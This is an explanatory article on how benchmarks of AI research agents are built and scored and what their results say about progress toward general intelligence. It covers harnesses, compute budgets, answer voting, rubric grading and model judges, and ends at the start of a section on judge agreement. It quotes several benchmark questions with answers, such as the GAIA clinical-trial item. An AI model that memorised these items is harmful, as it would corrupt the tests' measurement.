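# How tests of AI research agents are used to judge progress toward general intelligence

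## Research agents, AGI and the step from one to the other

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds, revises its plan and writes an answer or a long report with sources. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines these agents by their combination of "dynamic reasoning, adaptive planning, and iterative tool use". OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic all offer one, often under the name "deep research".

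Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some definitions are based on the range of tasks a system can do, others on its economic value or its capacity for discovery, so a system can be close to AGI under one definition and far from it under another.

People treat the test results of research agents as signs of how near AGI is. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), for instance, presented the company's agent as a significant step toward AGI. Judging such a claim requires knowing what a research agent does during a test and what else must be true for its score to support a conclusion about general intelligence.

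### A single run

Suppose someone wants the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A plain chatbot would answer from what its language model retained from training, while a research agent would search for the names. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* uses this question as an example and describes the steps the agent takes.

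A lead agent, which is a language model instructed to coordinate the work, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory. The model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the software truncates the text once it exceeds 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), so an unsaved plan could be lost. The lead agent then assigns parts of the job to subagents, which are other language models that work in parallel, each with its own objective and tools.

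Each subagent searches and reads. Search engines return only snippets of pages, which can mislead, so the instructions printed in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) require the model to open the page rather than answer from a snippet. After every result, the subagent looks for gaps in what it has found and writes the next query. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their agents tended to start with long, specific queries that returned few results, so they told the agents to start with short, broad queries and then narrow down. The subagents report back to the lead agent, which either sends out more subagents or decides that it has enough and writes up the findings. A separate citation agent then attaches a source to each claim in the report.

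Many research agents are simpler than this, with one model that repeatedly thinks, calls a tool and reads the result. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in such a loop on 203 research tasks from work and daily life. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 86 rounds per task, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) finds the same four stages in research agents however they are arranged: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. The first version of OpenAI's agent took 5 to 30 minutes to complete these stages.

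Early search agents followed a fixed workflow that engineers had written into their prompts, and *DeepPlanner* (2025) contrasts these with newer agents trained through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each final outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of run that scored well more likely. Engineers don't have to specify the order of the searches. OpenAI trained its agent this way on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and reports that it learned to plan and backtrack as a result. Because reinforcement learning and tests both need outcomes that a grader can score, the tasks an agent practised on may closely resemble the tasks later used to measure it.

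### Model and harness

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what a harness controls: what text the model sees at each step, how it calls tools, how the software parses its output, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. All of these can change a score. The same paper reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

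*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how the harness affects research agents' scores. GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a basic think-and-act loop, a design that writes a full plan before acting, and a design with a planner, an actor and a rater. On the middle difficulty level, the gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The basic loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so the 28-point gap can't be attributed to planning or rating alone, though tools are part of a harness too.

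Other measurements make the harness look less important. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and added a control that earlier comparisons lacked, rerunning the same model in the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun with no change. Where the data could bound the difference between two harnesses, the bound was 2 to 5 points. In the exceptions, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led a rival by 14 with another.

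I would not read the two studies as contradicting each other.

 

Liu and Han compared finished products on coding tasks with no internet access, so they did not test web search, where research harnesses can differ most. Starace compared a bare loop with more elaborate designs on tasks that depend on the web. Across a wider collection of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. The model usually matters more, but a score still depends on both. For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave all twelve of their models the same harness, and scores ran from 34.7% to 63.4%. Even that does not fully isolate the model's effect, since a harness can suit one model better than another.

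### Test-time compute

A score also depends on how much test-time compute the system may use. This is the computation it does while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, sometimes in tool calls, minutes or dollars. An agent can use it serially, in one long run with room to explore and correct mistakes, or in parallel, in several separate attempts. Parallel attempts raised the GAIA score of OpenAI's agent from 67.4% with one attempt per question to 72.6% with a consensus answer from 64 attempts.

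The token budget can have a large effect on an agent's score. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic's agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the budget deliberately, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. AISI concludes that capability is better described by a curve of performance against budget than by a single number, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is a lower bound.

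More compute does not always help, however. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Research probably falls in between, because an agent can check a date against a second source but has no comparable way to check whether it has weighed the evidence fairly. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that long runs reach a plateau and that parallel attempts help only as far as the system can pick out the right one.

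How well an agent performs on a given budget depends on its harness. In one experiment in *W&D* (2026), an agent that made one tool call at a time scored 66% on BrowseComp and cost $102.50 per 100 tasks. With three calls per turn, it scored 68% for $65.70 and finished in about 15 minutes on average instead of 25. Two published scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing both the harness and the budget.

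### Benchmarks and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds a third element, the phenomenon that the tasks and rule are meant to measure. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the tasks are school word problems, the rule is that an answer must exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

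A demonstration is one chosen success with no count of failures. In the board-member example, Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system found the correct answers and a single agent failed. This shows that the system can do such a task, but not how often it would succeed on similar ones. In the same article, Anthropic also gives a benchmark-style result, in which the multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. This result covers more than one question, but it is a relative gain, so the two scores could be 10% and 19%, or 50% and 95%.

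The *LIFESEARCH* results illustrate how much a demonstration can leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, yet it scored below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Someone could pick an impressive example from the other 162 without saying anything false. A single success is enough to support some claims, such as the claim that an AI can solve a particular open problem, but evidence for general ability must include the failures too.

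### Four steps from a score to AGI

The argument that leads from a benchmark result to a conclusion about AGI has four steps:

1. The system scored X on these tasks.
2. The score reflects skill at research.
3. That skill reflects general ability.
4. General ability at this level is progress toward AGI.

Each step relies on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 41% chance. If a step fails, this score is poor evidence about how close AGI is, but that would not show that AGI is far off.

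The steps need different kinds of evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality that they can only infer. For example, accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, expecting it to solve the textbook questions takes a fairly small inference. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert takes a much larger one, and larger inferences need stronger evidence. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

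The claim that a system scored X is a claim about a criterion, and supporting it mostly requires careful bookkeeping. Readers should have the tasks, the harness, the budget, the results of several runs, and some assurance that the system was not exposed to the answers beforehand. Repeated runs matter because scores can vary even when the system does not change. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged coding agent differed by up to 6 points, which is more than many reported improvements. Yet when Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

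Steps 2 and 3 require construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers offered at least some evidence of construct validity for their benchmark.

Inferring research skill from a score requires knowing whether the tasks cover what researchers do, including the parts that are hard to grade, and whether agents that score well also do good work outside the test. An agent might be very good at finding obscure facts but poor at judging which of two conflicting sources to believe. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, so the inference often relies on the test tasks resembling real research.

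Inferring general ability from skill at research requires evidence from other tests. Scores should rise and fall together on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely on tests of different ones (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings agreed about as well between "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests as they did within either group. A single general ability behind all the scores would produce this pattern, which would support step 3, but some of the agreement may come from the way the tests are marked. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similarity between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, especially for tests in which a language model grades free-form answers. This finding may not apply to research agents,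 because the benchmarks all involved a single exchange with no chain of searches, although language models commonly grade those agents' reports too.

Statistical methods for separating abilities do not settle the matter on their own. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that the number of distinct abilities an analysis finds depends as much on the rule for deciding which ones to keep as on the data. Another check is whether a measure predicts results on tests that were not used to build it, as a measure of general ability should.

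Step 4 depends on the definition of AGI as well as on data. If AGI means a system that can make new scientific discoveries, then discoveries count for more than a high score for summarising existing work. A definition based on competence across most paid work also calls for evidence from the many jobs that involve little research. Even with the definition fixed, a rise from 40% to 60% on research tasks could mean that a system is most of the way to AGI or that it has only mastered the easier tasks, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are and which abilities the benchmark left out.

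## Search tests with short answers

Research questions are easiest to grade when they have one short, fixed answer, such as a name or a number, because a grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the answer key. Developers of research agents often quote scores on three tests of this kind: GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam.

### GAIA

The questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) are meant to be tedious for people but not difficult. One of the easier ones asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90, and the person who wrote the question took eight minutes to find it with a web browser. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who looks smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and say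 which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

The questions fall into three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and level 3 questions may need any number of either. The agent gives its final answer in a set format, and a program looks for a near-exact match. These were the results at release:

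| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Average time per person | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| First page of a web search | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The scores for GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) and for humans are both a little generous. Mialon and colleagues picked the plugins by hand to suit each question. They kept a question only if at least one of two new annotators reached the question writer's answer, and then calculated the human score from those same attempts, so it could not have fallen below 50%. Even so, the overall gap between 92% for humans and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins is far too large for these choices to explain.

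Mialon and colleagues took this gap as evidence that GPT-4 could not reliably complete a chain of simple steps without a mistake, a weakness that making exams ever harder for people was not revealing. The model already scored 86% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects on which non-specialists score about 35%. They therefore proposed that the arrival of AGI "hinges on" a system being as robust as the average person on questions like GAIA's. They also connected GAIA to "t-AGI", which rates a system by the longest time limit, *t*, at which it still beats most human experts on most tasks. For GAIA, *t* would be between 6 and 18 minutes.

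The argument works better for ruling AGI out than for establishing it. A system that fails at things an ordinary person can do in ten minutes isn't generally intelligent, so GPT-4's 0% on level 3 was strong evidence against its being AGI. A system that passes has met only one requirement, because t-AGI is defined by comparison with experts on most tasks, whereas GAIA covers factual questions in English and compares systems with non-experts.

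### BrowseComp and questions written backwards

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025, with 1,266 questions whose answers are much harder to find. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, human trainers started with a fact and wrote a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify". Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard page that collects published scores, gives an example about a football match played between 1990 and 1994. The only other clues are a Brazilian referee, the number and timing of the yellow cards, and four substitutions, one of them for an early injury.

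Suppose, for example, that a question writer starts from a small museum and asks which local museum occupies a former railway station, opened in the 1970s, was founded by a retired schoolteacher and displays a boat that the founder's brother built. Say there are 20,000 local museums in the world, of which 1 in 40 is in a former station, 1 in 10 opened in the 1970s, 1 in 50 was founded by a schoolteacher and 1 in 100 displays a boat like that. No directory sorts museums by the founder's job. A searcher could list the 500 or so station museums and read about each, but at two minutes each this would take nearly 17 hours. Checking a proposed answer takes a couple of minutes, because the museum's history page should settle all four clues.

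The boat clue is meant to make the answer unique. If the clues are independent, the other three together fit 1 museum in 20,000, so on average they would also fit about one museum besides the intended one. Adding the boat cuts the expected number of other matches to about 0.01. Working backwards from an answer guarantees that the question has one, but the writer can't be certain that it has only one.

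OpenAI's trainers checked that GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and an early version of the deep research agent all failed on their questions. They also made five Google searches for each question to confirm that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

The first scores on Steel.dev's page were 0.6% for GPT-4o, 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing, 9.9% for o1 without browsing, and 51.5% for deep research. Browsing hardly helped GPT-4o because it could not use the browser persistently. o1 did better without web access, presumably by recalling candidates from its training and reasoning about which one fitted. The low scores are partly due to the screening, because the trainers had selected questions that these models got wrong. The deep research score also calls for caution, because OpenAI had trained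 that model on tasks in BrowseComp's style.

Accuracy on BrowseComp rises with test-time compute. The company Parallel tested its research agent on 100 of the questions at four settings, each with more compute than the last, and the agent scored 45%, 51%, 56% and 58%. The last gain in score was two questions. A "heavy thinking" mode raised the score of LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, from 56.6% to 73.1%.

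The way the questions are written helps explain this, because an agent that can check a candidate answer in two minutes can try many and stop when one passes. This fits AISI's explanation of when extra compute helps.

### Voting over repeated runs

An agent can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) attributes this variation on GAIA to live search results and the many reasoning steps that build on them. One remedy is to take the most common answer from many runs, as OpenAI did with 64 attempts per GAIA question. This raised the score on level 3, which has the hardest questions, from 47.6% to 58.0%, and the scores on levels 1 and 2 by about 4 points each.

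The right answer wins a vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly in 40% of its runs and gives each of twelve different wrong answers in 5%. In 64 runs, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about 3, so the vote is almost always right.

Now suppose that one wrong answer turns up in 45% of runs, the right answer in 40%, and the remaining 15% scatter. On average, the wrong answer gets about 29 votes and the right answer about 26. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote is right about 33% of the time, less often than a single run. Adding runs lowers that figure further, because the right answer is less likely to come out ahead by luck. With 1,000 runs, the vote is right only about 4% of the time.

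The same error recurs across runs when it has a common cause. In the museum example, a well-publicised station museum that fits three of the four clues could lead to the same wrong answer in many runs. All the runs use the same model and usually the same search engine, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who worked independently.

Developers sometimes report a different measure, the probability that at least one of N runs is right, which *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) calls Pass@N. For an agent that is right 40% of the time, Pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, whether its wrong answers vary or repeat. A user benefits from this only if they can recognise which run was right. This is often possible on BrowseComp, where the user can check each candidate answer against the clues, but much harder when a question offers nothing to check against.

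### Separating the agent from the search engine

On the live web, an agent's score depends partly on its search engine, and search results change over time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by having every agent search the same 100,195 saved documents.

To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for missing evidence. After this check, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues also had a model break each question into about seven simpler queries and saved the pages that Google returned for them. These distractors look relevant but mostly don't help. On average, a question has about 6 documents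 with evidence and 76 distractors.

Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change the search engine without changing anything else. They compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by words shared with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that ranks them by similarity of meaning.

| Model in the agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
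|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

The better search engine added 14 points for GPT-5 and more than doubled the score of Claude Opus 4. The model mattered even more, as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points with the same BM25 engine. GPT-5 also made more than twice as many searches per question.

Chen and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. The much smaller Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly with the documents, up from 10.4% with the better search engine. With the search engine, it averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to use the tool. The hard part of BrowseComp is therefore finding the documents, and most models can work out the answer once they have them. This supports treating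 a BrowseComp score as a measure of persistence and skill in searching, which is one part of research skill.

These results may not fully carry over to the open web. The benchmark kept only the 830 questions for which o3 and the students could assemble complete evidence, so it may have excluded some of the hardest. Its document collection is also small. Chen and colleagues' conclusions held when they enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, but they tested this only with the two weakest agents. *CORE* (2026) later evaluated agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions that other researchers had matched to a collection of 553 million documents, and on 232 questions that agents can answer from Wikipedia.

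BrowseComp-Plus also measures calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated agent is right about half the time when its stated confidence is 50%. With the better search engine, GPT-5 had a calibration error of 9%, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calibration can matter as much as accuracy to someone who relies on the answers, because an agent that is wrong 30% of the time is much more useful if it flags the answers most likely to be wrong.

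More effort does not reliably improve calibration. With the better search engine, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B went from 13.4% accuracy at low effort to 34.6% at high effort, and its calibration error fell from 36% to 28%. With BM25, the larger gpt-oss-120B tripled its accuracy from low to high effort, but its calibration error rose slightly, from 44% to 46%.

### Humanity's Last Exam with tools

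*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects questions at the edge of expert knowledge, whereas GAIA's questions are easy for ordinary people. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and the exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only the roughly 13,000 that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice. The rest have short answers, which a language model checks against the answer key.

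Without tools, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o3-mini 13.4%. The models in the first round of tests had calibration errors between 73% and 89%, so they usually assigned high confidence to their wrong answers. As with BrowseComp, the screening accounts for some of the low accuracy.

In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam using a browser and the programming language Python, twice the best score among the other models in OpenAI's table. Those models had no tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from searching. Humanity's Last Exam also required questions that a simple web search would not answer, though an agent can still benefit from looking up a specialised method or running a calculation.

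The effect of tools is clearer in later results that compare the same model with and without them. In figures R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, tools raised GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2% and Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. Both models could reach most of their score without tools. A high score on this exam is therefore weaker evidence of search ability than a high score on BrowseComp, even when both tests allow the same tools. Phan and colleagues also caution that high accuracy would "not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI, because the exam contains only structured academic problems.

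### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Scores on all three tests have risen quickly. On GAIA, the multi-agent system in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reached 26% five months after the test's release, and OpenAI's agent reached 67% the following February. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent comparison, ranked Claude Opus 4 first with 64.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2%. That is a difference of one question out of 165, but Opus cost $666 to run, while Sonnet cost $122.

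*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, has the most recent comparison of several developers' models on the other two tests. It does not include GAIA, whose answers OpenAI found in early 2025 to be widely leaked online.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | Mialon and colleagues |
| GAIA | Apr 2024 | MMAC-Copilot | 26% | *MMAC-Copilot* |
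| GAIA | Feb 2025 | OpenAI deep research, one run | 67% | OpenAI |
| GAIA | Oct 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 65% | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| BrowseComp | Apr 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5% | Steel.dev |
| BrowseComp | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | Steel.dev |
| BrowseComp | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, multi-agent | 93.3% | R&D World |
| BrowseComp | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |
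| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Feb 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 64.5% | R&D World |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | OpenAI |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the GAIA scores come from different parts of the question set, and the harnesses and budgets differ from row to row. Claude Mythos 5, for example, scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent, 5 points below its multi-agent score.

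BrowseComp is close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. The spread is about 14 questions out of 1,266, which could be due to chance in the selection of questions. Another point or two would be little evidence of progress, although the rise from 51.5% to above 90% in about a year was a large and real improvement in search.

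The models also rank differently on the two tests. GPT-6 Astra leads OpenAI's BrowseComp comparison, but on Humanity's Last Exam with tools it scores 57.2%, well below Claude Opus 5 (63.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (63.8%). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone inferring general ability from one of these scores would rank the models differently depending on which test they chose.

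### Parts of research that the tests leave out

In all three tests, someone else has chosen the question and knows that it has an answer. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, and sometimes recognise that the available evidence can't answer it. An agent taking BrowseComp, for example, can safely assume that more searching might find the answer.

The tests also avoid conflicts between sources. Many GAIA questions specify where the answer should come from, such as a particular website or Wikipedia as it stood in a given year. This keeps the answer unambiguous, but it also means the agent does not have to decide which source to trust. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask vaguer questions, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is hard to grade. BrowseComp's trainers likewise kept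 to facts with "single, indisputable, short answers". When OpenAI launched its deep research agent, it warned that the agent might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, a weakness that BrowseComp would not expose.

A correct final answer also does not show that the agent had good grounds for it. GAIA scores only the answer, not the steps that led to it. Chen and colleagues did examine citations. They found that with the better search engine, 92% of the documents o3 cited were ones the students had marked as evidence, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4. Some of the other citations may also have been useful, since the students had not labelled every relevant page.

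Many research questions have no single right answer. Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its buses with trams. Two careful reports could use the same figures for cost and passenger numbers, give different weight to disruption during construction, and reach opposite recommendations. A grader could use an answer key to check the figures, but not to judge which report weighed the considerations better.

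## Scoring long reports

Graders can't judge a long report against an answer key, so they check separate qualities, such as whether the report covers what an informed reader would expect and whether its sources support its claims. They usually use a rubric, which is a list of criteria they apply one at a time.

People could score the reports, but the volume is large. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents against 44,102 criteria, which required about 700,000 verdicts. Report benchmarks therefore mostly rely on a model judge, a language model that reads the report and decides whether it meets each criterion. The benchmarks differ more in where their criteria come from.

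### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks in 22 subject areas, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues based the mix of subjects on 44,019 research requests people had made to a chatbot with web search, and recruited experienced specialists to write the tasks. The benchmark gives each agent two sets of scores, called RACE and FACT.

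RACE grades the report's content and writing. The model judge first weights comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability for the task. It then writes weighted criteria for each of these and scores both the agent's report and a reference report against them. The weighted scores add up to a total for each report, and the agent's RACE score is its total divided by the sum of both totals.

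If the agent's report totals 0.72 and the reference totals 0.60, the RACE score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.60), or 0.545. Two equally good reports would give 0.5, so a total 20% higher than the reference's raises the score by only 0.045. If totals can't exceed 1, a perfect report would score 1 / 1.6, or 0.625, against this reference.

The judge compares each report with a reference because it tends to give uniformly high marks to reports it scores alone. All the references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025, and the judge was also a Gemini model.

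FACT checks the citations. A language model extracts each statement that has a link and removes duplicates. Software then fetches the linked page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are supported. FACT also counts how many supported citations an agent provides per task.

| Agent (2025) | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task |
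|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Gemini's score of 48.9 means that its reports were about as good as the references, not half as good as they should have been. This is unsurprising because the references came from the same product. OpenAI's 47.0 means that its total was about 89% as high as the reference's.

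The columns for citation accuracy and quantity need to be read together. Gemini supplied by far the most supported citations, but its accuracy implies that each report also had roughly 25 unsupported ones, compared with about 3 for Perplexity. Verifying everything in Gemini's report would therefore be much harder. FACT also checks only statements that have a link, so a false claim without a citation doesn't lower an agent's FACT score.

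### Criteria written by people

When a model writes the criteria, it may miss what a knowledgeable person would look for. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write all the criteria. The benchmark has 101 prompts on subjects from business planning to consumer purchases, with 2,593 criteria. For each prompt, one person drafted the request and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and knew the subjects they chose, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them.

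Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes, so a report loses points for meeting them. The judge gives full credit, half credit or none on each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of these credits divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose the rubric for a report explaining a medical treatment has three positive criteria: how the treatment works (weight 5), its side effects (3) and its cost (2). A report that explains how the treatment works, gets half credit for side effects and omits the cost scores 5 + 1.5 + 0 out of 10, or 65%. If the report also recommends an unsafe dose, its score falls to 25% if the rubric has a criterion with a weight of −4 for that error, but stays at 65% if it doesn't.

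Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. With no credit for partly met criteria, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. The agents were good at covering what the prompt asked for and presenting it clearly. Around half of their failures were in covering points the prompt left unstated, such as the side effects in the example above, or in combining information from several sources. Scores also dropped as tasks required longer chains of reasoning.

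Sharma and colleagues attribute these failures to fundamental limits in how the systems are built, partly because leading agents also score below 50% on DeepResearch Bench. That comparison doesn't work, because a score of 50% on that benchmark means parity with a reference report. Tests of three products in 2025 are also limited evidence for a claim about what such systems can ever do.

Scores from different rubrics can't be compared over time either. The best score in the *LIFESEARCH* tests of October 2026 was 63.4%, lower than Gemini's 67.7% a year earlier, even though the models had improved a great deal. Wang and colleagues, who built *LIFESEARCH*, used different tasks, gave no partial credit and tightened the tasks that proved too easy. A rubric score measures how much of a list of criteria a report satisfied, and the people who write the list decide how demanding it is.

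### Breadth and depth

A report that says a little about ten aspects of a subject might meet the same number of criteria as one that examines three of them thoroughly, so adding up criteria can hide the difference. *DRBench Pro* scores breadth and depth separately.

Huang and colleagues started from 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 subject areas, and followed links outward from each one for up to three steps to build a tree of related topics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep and selected three groups of ten branches from each tree, giving 144 test cases. For each case, the model then wrote a research request, which is all the agent sees, and one criterion for every link in that case's part of the tree.

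If the starting article were about trams, one branch might lead to electric traction, then to overhead wires, then to the cost of maintaining them. Each link becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two topics. *DRBench Pro* has 44,102 of these criteria, or about 306 per case.

Breadth measures how well the report covers the ten branches, with equal weight for each. Depth measures how far the report follows the chains within them. The depth score gives most weight to the chains the report developed best, and reduces the credit for a distant topic if the report skipped the links leading to it. The overall score for a case is the geometric mean of breadth and depth (the square root of their product).

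A report with a breadth of 0.81 and a depth of 0.36 therefore scores √(0.81 × 0.36), or 0.54. The ordinary average would be 0.585. The geometric mean is lower because it penalises imbalance, so an agent can't fully make up for shallow treatment by mentioning more topics.

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.09% | 61.91% | 57.04% |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.06% | 53.69% | 50.98% |
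| o3 Deep Research | 45.77% | 54.32% | 49.45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.13% | 53.96% | 47.80% |

The overall figures are averages of the 144 case scores, so they differ slightly from the geometric mean of the two columns beside them.

There is decent evidence that the structure brings scores closer to expert judgment. Three experts rated 72 reports, and Huang and colleagues tested how closely different scoring methods matched the experts' ranking of the reports on each case. The geometric mean had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' overall ratings, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of criteria met (1 would be perfect agreement).

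The 57% figure is harder to interpret in absolute terms. The requests are broad, and no sensible author would mention all 306 relationships behind one of them. Some of the missing 43% is probably material readers would not want.

The score also depends on which model built the test. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten cases from the same starting articles. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to say how much of the original lead came from having a Claude model select the material. The harness also affected scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in the researchers' framework, which searched a saved copy of Wikipedia, which was also the source of the criteria.

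### How well model judges agree with people

All of these scores rely on a model judge, so the benchmark builders compared their judges with human graders.

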